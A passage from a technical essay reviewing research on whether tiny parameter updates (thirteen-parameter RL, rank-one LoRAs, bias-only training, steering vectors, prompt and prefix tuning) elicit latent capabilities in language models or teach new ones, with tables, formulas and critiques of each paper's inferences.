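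How impressive the successes are depends on which of the paper's two untuned scores is right, 76% or 88.2%. Morris and colleagues also report that 120 parameters recover 95% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, which puts the fully tuned model at about 96%. From these figures we can work out gap recovered under each baseline:

| Training | Parameters | Score | Gap recovered from 76% | Gap recovered from 88.2% |
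|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 13 | 91% | 75% | 36% |
| Reinforcement | 120 | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| Supervised | 13 | 83% | 35% | Below untuned |
| Supervised | 120 | 84% | 40% | Below untuned |

The lower figure may be a slip, since 76.0% is also the results table's score for the untuned 3B model. But it's more likely that untuned models were scored differently in the two sets of experiments. In a separate experiment, apparently with the 3B model, a tiny update raised the GSM8K score to 70%, which Morris and colleagues describe as an improvement of over ten points. That model must have started below 60%, but the results table lists it at 76% before training. SimpleRL-Zoo, the paper that supplied the table's untuned scores, may have used a different prompt or method of extracting answers.

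If that is right, the 7B model could already solve 88% of the problems under suitable conditions, and about twelve of the fifteen points gained by training thirteen parameters were available without training. In that case the ability was certainly latent, but no adapter was needed to show it, and we learn little from GSM8K about whether the test works on harder cases.

The second set of experiments is more informative. Morris and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on 8,523 harder problems and tested them on six maths benchmarks. Applying the gap-recovered formula to their average scores gives:

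| Trainable parameters | 3B-Instruct | 7B-Instruct | 7B-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 16 | 29% | 66% | not reported |
| 49 to 63 | 47% | 62% | not reported |
| 196 to 252 | 80% | 87% | 29% |
| 392 to 504 | 88% | 95% | 70% |
| 6,272 to 8,064 | 82% | 91% | 70% |
| 100,352 to 129,024 | 93% | 96% | 80% |

Some of the variation is noise, since AIME24 has only 30 problems and a single one changes the 7B-Instruct figure by about four percentage points. But the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Math are too different to be noise, and they make it harder to treat the parameter count as a measure of how much a model already knows. This model had extra training on mathematics, so it presumably has at least as much mathematical ability stored as the general-purpose 7B model. Yet 196 parameters recovered only 29% of its gap, compared with 87% for the general-purpose model.

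The most likely reason is that the maths model hasn't had instruction tuning. Its untuned GSM8K score was 65.5%, and training raised it to 90.2%, so the update had to supply a good deal of behaviour that the Instruct model had already learned. Its gap was also wider, at 22.3 points compared with 14.9, but 392 parameters added about as many points to the maths model (15.6) as to the Instruct model (14.1). The number of parameters needed seems to depend on how far a model's default behaviour is from what the benchmark rewards, as well as on what the model knows.

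### What the small updates might be changing

Morris and colleagues found that larger models need to train fewer parameters to reach 95% of their fully tuned score. That threshold favors larger models because they start closer to it. In the results table for GSM8K, the untuned 7B model already reaches 96% of its fully tuned score, and the untuned 3B model reaches 87%. Measuring how much of the gap between the untuned and fully tuned scores an update recovers avoids this problem, and the trend still holds. Sixteen parameters recovered 29% of the gap at 3B, while thirteen recovered 66% at 7B. We should expect this if larger models store more of what the task needs and the update only has to select it.

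Model family matters as well as model size. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to perform equally well. Qwen3-8B scored 94.7% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters and about 82% with one. Llama needed 500 to reach 85% and barely improved with fewer than five, although full fine-tuning brought its maximum score close to Qwen's.

One possible explanation, raised by Morris and colleagues, is that Qwen's training data included problems like those in the benchmarks. A model that had memorised solutions might need only a small update to recall them. It would correctly pass the sufficiency test, because the solutions would already be in its weights. But the latent ability would be recall, so an evaluator who reported latent reasoning would be wrong. The harder benchmarks don't settle this, because even AIME24, an exam from early 2024, is older than the Qwen2.5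 models. Problems written after the models were trained would be a better check. Even without contamination, differences in architecture or pretraining might explain the result.

On the harder problems, larger updates tended to produce both longer responses and higher rewards, which offers some support for Morris and colleagues' theory that only the model's style had to change. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model that reasons better may also write more. Researchers could test the theory fairly easily by prompting the untuned model to write out longer working and measuring how much of the gap with the tuned model disappears.

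### Rank one at 32 billion parameters

Experiments with supervised training suggest that a change of style isn't enough unless the model already has some underlying ability. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct models on just 29 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. The 32B model improved substantially at solving problems. The 1.5B and 7B models improved slightly or got worse, even though their validation loss fell, meaning they had become better at predicting text like R1's.

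A rank-one adapter with 0.03% as many parameters as the 32B model also produced substantial gains. The paper takes this as evidence that the larger model's gains don't come merely from having more trainable parameters, and suggests that general reasoning may be partially latent in larger models. That seems plausible, but larger models might also be better at learning new things from a few examples, and limiting the rank doesn't rule this out.

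The 7B result also can't show that the ability was missing, because training thirteen parameters with reinforcement learning substantially improved a Qwen2.5-Instruct model of the same size.

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-one adapter for the 32B model on 1,000 of R1's solutions and compared it with full fine-tuning. Of their three benchmarks, only GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, falls outside mathematics.

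| Benchmark | Untuned | Rank one | Full | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapter's size is weak evidence that it elicited an ability the model already had. It has nearly 10 million parameters, just under 0.03% of the model's 32 billion, and the training set has roughly 10 million tokens. The content of the training set is better evidence. A thousand solutions to other problems are unlikely to contain the physics and chemistry tested in GPQA-Diamond, so the model probably knew the science already. But its way of reasoning about the science came from R1 and may have been partly new.

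People can inspect rank-one adapters because each one computes a single number at every token. Ward and colleagues looked for the text that made each of the 448 numbers large. One was consistently large at the word "Wait", which R1 often writes before reconsidering a step. Others were large at mathematical symbols. When the researchers removed all the adapters on attention matrices, the model still did better than the untuned model. When they removed those on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, it did badly on all three benchmarks and scored below the untuned model on one.

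These findings are compatible with the adapter bringing out habits such as backtracking. But when Ward and colleagues tried to cause backtracking by activating individual directions, the results were inconclusive. They needed more than 50 times the normal strength to get a noticeable effect, and at that strength the model tended to backtrack whichever way they meant to steer it.

Nobody seems to have repeated the thirteen-parameter experiment outside mathematics, and Morris and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to science or creative writing. The closest match in size is the work on randomly chosen parameters in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, which covered several subject areas.

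*Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) reports results for larger adapters, trained with supervision on reasoning examples and tested in maths, science and programming. At 7B, adapters of rank 64 and 128 recovered most of the gains from full fine-tuning, but at 3B even rank 128 fell far short. The effect of model size therefore seems to extend beyond mathematics, though according to the paper, optimisation details may partly explain the 3B result.

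### Copying a reinforcement-trained model

If small updates select among things a model can already do, ordinary reinforcement learning, which can change every weight, might do the same. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They had an untuned model write solutions to maths problems and recorded, at every token, which token a reinforcement-trained version of the model preferred.

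Across four pairs of models, the trained and untuned models disagreed on the next token at about 1% to 4% of positions. Where they disagreed, the trained model's token was almost always among the untuned model's five most likely, and on average ranked about second. The paper's text reports no exceptions, but its results show them at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. The disagreements were concentrated where the untuned model's next-token predictions were uncertain.

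To show that these few tokens matter, Akgül and colleagues let the untuned model write and replaced its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. That result was almost guaranteed, because both models always pick their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement produces the trained model's answer word for word. The useful finding is that it took so few corrections.

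A low rate of disagreement between the tuned and untuned models also doesn't mean that the untuned model could easily have produced the same solutions. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens and the models disagree at 2% of them. If the untuned model had a one in five chance of making each of those ten choices, it would make all ten about once in ten million attempts. This exaggerates the difficulty, because there may be many other correct solutions, but a model may still practically never write a sequence whose tokens are each plausible. Whether training that makes such a sequence likely counts as "elicitation" depends on which of the rival definitions one uses.

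Akgül and colleagues then measured how large an adapter had to be to reproduce what reinforcement learning had changed. They trained LoRA adapters on the untuned models to match the reinforcement-trained models' token probabilities, using the latter's solutions to 100 randomly chosen problems. Rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices matched the reinforcement-trained models on both GSM8K and MATH-500. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 23.3% untuned and 49.2% after reinforcement learning. A rank-32 adapter with 8.7 million parameters reached 49.5%, and a rank-8 adapter on a single type of matrix, with 688,000 parameters, reached 48.2%, closing 96% of the gap.

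So the change that reinforcement learning made was compact, but it wasn't necessarily elicitation. Training an adapter to match the probabilities of many tokens at every position gives it far more information than a right-or-wrong reward would. And if reinforcement learning had taught the model a new but simple trick, a small adapter could have copied that too.

Another experiment by Akgül and colleagues supports their conclusion better, because it doesn't copy a trained model. They sampled 20 solutions to each of 50 problems from the untuned model, keeping only problems that it solved some of the time. They then trained a rank-32 adapter to favour the choices that led to correct answers and avoid those that led to wrong ones, but only at positions where the model was uncertain. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29.8% to 50.2% on MATH-500, compared with 49.6% for a version trained with full reinforcement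 learning. The model wrote all the reasoning in the training data, and the only outside help was the problems and a check on each answer, so it is difficult to see where a new mathematical method could have come from.

Mistral-7B averaged 5.6% on the six benchmarks before training, 8.9% after training with this method, and 5.5% after full reinforcement learning. This kind of training has little to reinforce when a model almost never succeeds.

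Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti, in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, on a single graphics card for less than a day, and found that rank-8 adapters consistently failed. Most likely, a short run of reinforcement learning couldn't find an update that would have fit in a rank-8 adapter. In the rank-8 results above, an adapter of that size held nearly all of the improvement in Qwen2.5-1.5B when it had a trained model to copy, so the failure probably doesn't mean that the models had no reasoning ability to bring out or that rank 8 was too small to do it. The comparison is imperfect because the models and training conditions were not identical.

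## Training only biases or normalisation parameters

A rank-one adapter shifts a layer's output along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the input. A trained bias is more restricted because it adds the same constant for every input. Training only such constants works surprisingly well even in networks whose weights are random. This weakens the inference researchers tend to draw when bias-only training works, which is that the ability was latent because constants seem unlikely to teach a model much.

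### What a constant can change

A unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, sums them, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. The common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a ReLU unit computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$$

Many networks also have normalisation layers, which bring activations to a standard scale, then multiply each one by a trained gain γ and add a trained shift β. Training only biases, gains and shifts leaves w unchanged, so each unit still responds to the same pattern in its inputs. Training can change how strongly the unit responds and how much of the pattern is needed to activate it. It can also switch the unit off by setting the gain to zero or making the bias so negative that the sum never rises above zero.

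Switching units off can be enough to change what a network does. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, four hidden units, and these frozen weights:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + b_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x + b_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + b_3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x + b_4)$$

If all four biases are zero, the terms cancel and the output is always zero. A bias of −10 silences a unit for every allowed input, and the remaining units form a smaller network:

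| b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | b₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 | The absolute value of x |
| 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | x |
| −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −x |

Silencing other combinations of units gives nine functions in all. Less extreme biases give more functions, since with b₁ = −0.5 the first unit responds only when x is above 0.5. One could say that the absolute-value function was latent in this network, because no weight had to change, or equally that the biases specified it.

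### BitFit

Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) first demonstrated this on language models in *BitFit*. They trained only the bias terms of BERT and RoBERTa, along with a small classifier for each task. The biases are 0.09% of BERT-Base's parameters, or roughly 100,000. Averaged over the GLUE tasks, BERT-Base scored 82.4 with this method and 82.3 with full fine-tuning. BERT-Large scored 84.2 with this method and 84.1 with full fine-tuning, and RoBERTa-Base scored 84.6 and 85.3.

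The averages conceal a pattern in the amount of training data. These are some of the BERT-Base scores, including CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical:

| Task | Training examples | Frozen | Biases only | Full | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 56.9 | 72.3 | 70.5 | 113% |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 81.1 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 118% |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 31.9 | 58.8 | 56.4 | 110% |
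| SST-2 | 67,000 | 81.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 101% |
| QQP | 364,000 | 62.4 | 84.0 | 87.1 | 87% |
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 42.4 | 81.4 | 83.5 | 95% |

Ben-Zaken and colleagues compared bias-only training with full fine-tuning on increasingly large subsets of SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Bias-only training did better with little data, and full fine-tuning did better with more.

BitFit concludes that its results support the view that fine-tuning is "mainly about exposing knowledge induced by language-modeling training", rather than learning new linguistic knowledge. The difference between its results on small and large datasets makes this less convincing. Full fine-tuning usually reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training examples and dropped more on new ones than bias-only training did, so bias-only training may have matched it on the small datasets partly because full fine-tuning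 overfitted. On the large datasets, bias-only training did worse than full fine-tuning, perhaps because the extra data taught the model something that it couldn't learn by changing only the biases.

The paper also compares training the biases with training an equal number of randomly chosen weights. BERT-Base averaged 62.1 when frozen and 78.5 with the random weights trained, which closed 81% of the gap to full fine-tuning. Training the biases closed all of it. Biases have a similar advantage in random networks, so their advantage here is weak evidence that pretraining made abilities especially accessible through biases.

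### Constants that improve reasoning

Many recent language models, including Llama, have no bias terms, but researchers can add them. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one trainable vector at the end of each layer and froze everything else. A constant vector added to a model's hidden states is called a steering vector. People usually compute steering vectors by comparing a model's activations on contrasting prompts, but Sinii and colleagues trained theirs with reinforcement learning on maths problems, rewarding a correct final answer inside a LaTeX box. They report that the vectors add about 131,000 parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model, an increase of about 0.0016%.

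The table gives accuracy after training and testing on the same dataset.

| Model | Dataset | Untuned | Vectors only | Full | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 100% |
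| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 92% |

The untuned scores near 1% probably reflect a failure to box answers more than an inability to do the arithmetic, because a correct answer without a box scores zero. Much of the gain in those rows may therefore come from learning the format. The Instruct model is a better test, and the vectors did well there too. The 116% is also suspicious because a rank-four LoRA reached 53.7% on the same task, so full fine-tuning seems to have gone badly. Sinii and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings.

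In the paper's tests on MATH, vectors trained on GSM8K's grade-school problems scored within four percentage points of vectors trained on MATH for all four models. For Llama-3.1-8B, they scored slightly higher. This fits elicitation particularly well, because if the vectors were storing methods for particular kinds of problem, those trained on the easier dataset should have scored much lower.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), finds that the vector in the last layer mostly affects the first token of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. The vector in the layer before makes symbols that structure the text and words that describe a process more likely. A user could ask for these things in a prompt, so it is plausible that the vectors start the model on a kind of answer it could already write.

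The argument for latency still needs the premise that adding constants strengthens existing features rather than creating new ones. Sinii and colleagues assume this of steering vectors without testing it. Even if it is true, the model might be combining those features in a way it never had before.

### The same method in image generators

In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to models that generate images and video. For each of eight models that others had improved with reinforcement learning, they fitted steering vectors to make the version before that training imitate the improved model's outputs. The vectors for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium contain 288,768 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA adapter trained with reinforcement learning. Each model used the same vectors for every prompt and token.

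The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement in the six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in the two video models. The improved skills included writing requested words legibly and placing several objects correctly. Training only the vectors with reinforcement learning, without an improved model to imitate, produced slightly larger gains than the original ones on both rewards that Meral and colleagues tried.

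It is strange that one constant can help a model to write whatever words a prompt requests. The explanation is that later layers combine the constant with activations that do depend on the prompt. In attention, each token has a query, which it compares with other tokens' keys to decide how much information to take from each. Suppose an image token gives a share m of its attention to the text tokens, and training adds the same vector δ to all the text keys. If q is the image token's query and d the length of the vectors, the new share m′ satisfies

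$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\, e^{\,q \cdot \delta/\sqrt{d}}$$

The change depends on q, which differs between tokens and prompts. If training also added δ to the image keys, every key would gain the same factor and the effect would cancel. This is why the key biases in BERT didn't change at all during BitFit training.

Meral and colleagues tested this route by making the image tokens read the original model's text keys and values. The steering vectors then kept only 20.5% of their gain in legible writing, and the reinforcement-trained model kept 26.4% of its gain. This suggests that the vectors and the full training work in much the same way.

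The effect of steering depends on how the constant vectors are found and where they are added. Meral and colleagues recovered 94.4% of the gain in legible writing when they fitted the vectors, but only 21.5% when they averaged the activation differences between the two models. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) reports that vectors added after a whole transformer block can produce changes that vectors added after its feed-forward part cannot. A weak result from steering is therefore poor evidence that an ability is missing.

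### Constants in random networks

In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze image classifiers at their random starting weights and trained only the gains and shifts of the normalisation layers. In a 110-layer network, these make up about 8,300 of the 1.7 million parameters. Training them alone gave 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing and 93.3% for training every parameter. This recovered 71% of the gap between guessing and full training without any pretraining.

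Accuracy depended on how many random features were available. A 14-layer network reached 48%, the same network made 32 times wider reached 73%, and one with 866 layers reached 82%. On the harder ImageNet photographs, a 200-layer network had the right label among its top five guesses only 32% of the time, so random features seem less adequate for harder tasks.

Training turned some features off almost completely. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the gains ended up within 0.01 of zero, and setting those gains to exactly zero did not reduce accuracy. Frankle and colleagues also trained two randomly chosen weights per feature instead of its gain and shift, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 to 21 points lower. Ben-Zaken and colleagues found the same advantage over randomly chosen parameters in BERT. Stored knowledge can't explain the advantage in Frankle and colleagues' networks, so it probably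 arises because a parameter that acts on a whole feature has more effect than a single weight.

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and frozen random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if only its biases are adjusted. For any chosen accuracy, a suitable setting of the biases exists with probability arbitrarily close to 1, provided the layer is wide enough. They prove a similar result for recurrent networks, which process sequences, over finite stretches of time.

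The proof scales up the four-unit example. Some ordinary network approximates the function, and a wide enough random layer will almost certainly contain a close copy of each of that network's units. Very negative biases can then switch off all the other units. However, the proof requires an impractically wide layer. To copy a network with three hidden units, matching each parameter to within 0.05 with 90% probability, it requires 8.34 trillion units.

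The requirements are much looser in practice. Williams and colleagues kept one set of random weights and trained a separate set of 32,000 biases for each of seven image-classification tasks. On most of the tasks, this did about as well as training all of the roughly 25 million parameters. In another experiment, they took a layer of 10,000 random units and compared training the biases with only switching units on or off. Switching gave 91.9% accuracy on handwritten digits, with about 4,500 units on, and training the biases gave 93.4%.

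Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, prove an exact result with a more reasonable width. Take any ReLU network with l layers of width d, bounded weights and bounded inputs. A random network with 2l layers, alternately d² and d units wide, can reproduce it perfectly, with probability 1, if one sets only the gains and shifts. Large shifts first keep every unit in the wide layers above zero, where ReLU has no effect. Each pair of random matrices W₁ and W₂ then acts as a single matrix, which has to equal the target's weight matrix W*:

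$$W_2\,\Gamma\,W_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{d^2} \gamma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top} = W^*$$

Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains, u_j is a column of W₂, and v_j is a row of W₁. The sum combines d² random rank-one matrices, and since W* has d² entries, d² gains are just enough to match it. Reproducing a layer 100 units wide therefore requires a random layer 10,000 units wide. If the target matrix has rank r, a width of dr is enough, and skip connections allow a deeper network to be narrower. Giannou and colleagues note that gradient-based training might not find these settings.

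### When selection counts as elicitation

A wide enough random network thus contains any function, in the sense that some choice of constants produces it. It would be absurd to call all these functions latent, just as it would be for digit recognition in the random LeNet that needed only 290 trained numbers. The constants that turn a random network into a classifier must supply the predictive structure, so training them teaches the network the capability, even though every feature existed beforehand.

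When training selects among random features, each trained bias or gain seems to be worth roughly one ordinary weight. The construction by Giannou and colleagues uses about as many gains as there are weights in the network it reproduces. Williams and colleagues found a similar result on images of clothing, where networks with trained biases did slightly worse than fully trained networks with the same number of trained parameters.

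A rough check on any bias-only result is therefore to ask whether a small network with that many weights could learn the task from scratch. A crude sentiment classifier might fit in 100,000 weights, so BitFit's score on SST-2 is weak evidence that the ability was latent. It is much less plausible that a network with 131,000 weights could read English word problems and write out solutions, so most of what Llama needed for GSM8K must have been in its pretrained weights. The exchange rate comes from simple networks, not transformers. Repeating the training on a randomly initialised copy of the model would be a more direct check.

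Constants added to a model's activations can supply something new when the model already has most of what a task needs. Meral and colleagues fitted steering vectors to imitate adapters that had taught an image model to draw six fictional people. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the adapters' gain in likeness, and a LoRA of the same size recovered more. The model could already draw faces, but its weights can't have contained these fictional ones, so the vectors must have supplied at least part of the likeness. An evaluator who treated recovering 80% of the gain as proof of elicitation would have wrongly concluded that the model could already draw these people.

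## Prompt tuning and prefix tuning

Prompt tuning freezes the whole network, including its biases, and trains only extra input vectors placed before the text. It seems close to pure elicitation, since people already bring out models' abilities by writing prompts. However, a trained prompt doesn't have to correspond to any words, so it can do things that no written prompt of the same length can.

### Hard prompts, soft prompts and prefixes

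A hard prompt is a string of ordinary tokens. The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. A soft prompt is a sequence of trainable vectors that the model uses directly, without a lookup. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put these vectors in front of the embedded text and adjusted them by gradient descent. A soft prompt of p vectors has p × e trainable parameters, where e is the length of an embedding.

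Soft tokens can hold much more information than hard ones. In the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model, each soft token consists of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. A hard token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits.

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, put trainable vectors before the input of every layer, not just the first. Such a prefix can reproduce the effect of any soft prompt, which can in turn reproduce the effect of any hard prompt, but the reverse is not true. Performance dropped significantly when they trained only the vectors at the input layer. Longer prefixes improved performance up to about 200 positions for summarising text and 10 for describing tables in words, after which it fell slightly.

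### How the gap closed with size

Lester and colleagues compared soft prompts with full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight difficult English-understanding tasks, using five sizes of T5. Soft prompts did worse at the smaller sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion parameters. At that size, full fine-tuning used over 20,000 times as many task-specific parameters as a 100-token soft prompt. Matching full fine-tuning was impressive in 2021 because written prompts did much worse. GPT-3, a far larger model, scored 71.8 with a few examples in its prompt, while a fully fine-tuned T5 scored 89.3.

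As with the smallest adapters, a likely explanation is that larger models already store more of what the tasks require. Their longer embeddings, which give 100 soft tokens more parameters, are unlikely to be the main reason, because the largest model gave strong results with a single soft token, while most smaller models needed several.

Lester and colleagues also found failures that are weak evidence about ability. T5 was pretrained to fill gaps in text, and its outputs during that training always began with a special marker. Soft prompts often couldn't override this pattern. On many tasks, the mid-sized models never produced a valid label and scored zero. After 100,000 more steps of predicting ordinary text, soft prompts worked reliably and improved steadily with model size. The extra training may have added some ability, but it contained no labelled examples of the tasks, so it probably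 helped mostly by changing how the models wrote.

### What a prefix does to attention

Petrov, Torr and Bibi argue in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that prefixes can bring out skills from pretraining but can't teach a model a task that needs new attention patterns. Their argument starts from the attention formula.

Suppose a layer receives the vectors x₁ to xₙ. A frozen matrix H scores how well two positions match, and a frozen matrix V determines what each position passes on. Position i gives position j a share Aᵢⱼ of its attention, so its output is

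$$t_i = \sum_j A_{ij} V x_j$$

Now put one trainable vector s in front. It takes a share aᵢ of the attention:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{x_i^\top H s}}{e^{x_i^\top H s} + \sum_r e^{x_i^\top H x_r}}$$

The prefix adds a term to the denominator for every other position but leaves their numerators alone. All the original shares therefore shrink by the same factor, to (1 − aᵢ)Aᵢⱼ, and the new output is

$$t_i' = (1 - a_i)\,t_i + a_i V s$$

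If a token originally gave 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another, and the prefix takes half of the token's attention, the two words get 30% and 15%. The first still gets twice as much as the second, whatever share the prefix takes.

The added term always points in the direction Vs, and the input affects only its size. This is more flexible than a trained bias, which adds the same amount every time, but it is still very restricted. A prefix of several vectors can in principle mix several directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that the division of attention among the prefix positions stayed nearly constant across inputs, so the direction of the added term varied little.

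### Known skills and novel ones

To test the argument, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of ten digits and then tried to change their task. One model was trained only to sort in ascending order. Others were trained on four tasks in equal proportions: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. The input didn't indicate which task to perform, so before any tuning these models performed one of the four more or less at random.

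| Tasks in pretraining | Target task | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy after changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort | Descending sort | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| All four | Each of the four | 90% to 98% | High (full fine-tuning) |
| All four | Ascending sort, then add one | 93% | Not reported |
| All four | Count how often each digit occurs | 0% to 1% | 92% (rank-one LoRA) |

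The second row is a clear case of elicitation. The attention layer seems to work on all four tasks at once, and the prefix pushes its output towards one of them. The third row is harder to classify because the untuned model never performed the combined task, though it had both parts. Whether it counts as elicitation probably depends on whether elicitation is defined by stored structure or by reachable outputs.

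In the counting task, the rank-one LoRA and a prefix of twelve vectors had the same number of parameters, and the models were pretrained in the same way. The LoRA reached 92% and the prefix 0%. A successful prefix is therefore better evidence of latency than a successful LoRA of the same size, at least in small models like these.

Petrov and colleagues also suggest using prefixes as a diagnostic, because a model that fails with a prefix probably lacks one of the skills the task needs. The T5 results and experiments on larger language models both give reason to doubt this.

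### The reply that attention patterns do change

The formula shows that a prefix can't change relative attention within a layer whose inputs stay the same. But the prefix changes that layer's outputs, which are the next layer's inputs. If we ignore the feed-forward layer between them and write μ for Vs, the next layer's score for positions i and j, using its own matrix H₂, is

$$(1-a_i)(1-a_j)\,t_i^\top H_2 t_j + a_j(1-a_i)\,t_i^\top H_2\mu + a_i(1-a_j)\,\mu^\top H_2 t_j + a_i a_j\,\mu^\top H_2\mu$$

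Only the first term directly compares the two original outputs, and the prefix can shrink it but not enlarge it. The other terms can still change which positions get the most attention. Petrov and colleagues derive this formula and conclude that prefixes are less expressive than full fine-tuning, even in deeper models.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, measured attention in modern language models and found that prefixes changed it significantly, and more so as they got longer. The models still performed badly, so Wang and colleagues look for the cause elsewhere. They blame the fact that prefix and input compete for the same attention. When aᵢ is close to 1, the prefix crowds out the input, and when aᵢ is close to 0, as it may be with a long input, the prefix hardly matters. Their own method avoids the competition by moving the trained term outside the attention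 calculation:

$$t_i' = t_i + \phi(q_i)^\top M$$

Here qᵢ is the position's query, φ is a fixed function and M is a trainable matrix. They tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat on one example per class and got these accuracies:

| Dataset | Prefix | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 5.6% | 36.2% | 32.7% | 45.2% |
| DBpedia | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| BigBench | 21.3% | 67.4% | 38.8% | 71.2% |

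The new method's success doesn't prove that competition was the problem, since M also gives training more freedom than a prefix does. Changed attention patterns don't refute Petrov and colleagues' argument either, because a prefix might change attention without being able to produce the pattern a task needs. The two papers agree that a prefix can affect attention in later layers but disagree about why prefixes perform poorly.

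These scores weaken the case for using prefixes to test whether a capability was latent. One example per class could hardly have taught LLaMA2 to recognise emotions, so most of the ability it showed on GoEmotions with LoRA probably came from pretraining, and the prefix failed to elicit that ability.

### A Bayesian account of prompting

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence about which task the model is facing. Suppose pretraining draws a task τ at random, generates a sequence from it, and trains the network to predict each token. A network that learns this perfectly predicts as a Bayesian would, weighting each task by how probable it is given the text so far. Adding a prompt s gives

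$$P(x_n \mid s, x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid s, x_{<n})\, d\tau$$

In this picture, prompting can only shift probability among tasks that already have nonzero probability under the model. If the target is one task from the pretraining distribution, some long enough hard prompt will make the model predict it almost optimally. If the target is a mixture of tasks, or requires behaviour unlike anything in pretraining, there may be no such prompt.

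For example, a model trained on coins of every bias equally often should ideally predict another head with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. To make it predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, we could give it a prompt with one head and five tails, which puts the probability at 2/8, or 25%. But six flips are weak evidence of the bias, so three heads in a row would raise the prediction to 5/11, or 45%, when it should stay at 20%. A much longer prompt would fix this.

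A mixture is harder to match with a prompt. Suppose someone randomly picks one of two coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time, and flips it repeatedly. After six heads and four tails, an ideal predictor assigns 94% probability to the second coin and 76% to heads on the next flip. The model pretrained on all biases gives heads a probability of 7/12, or 58%. Adding flips to the prompt doesn't help, because they concentrate the model's probability around a single bias, and the mixture requires probability at two. There are exceptions, such as when pretraining contained only two coins.

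### The coin experiments

Genewein and colleagues tested this on two networks: a Transformer with one attention layer, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. They pretrained both on flips of coins with random biases, then tuned them on sequences of 50 flips and tested them on sequences of 200. Their main measure was regret, the extra prediction error compared with a predictor that knows the coin's bias.

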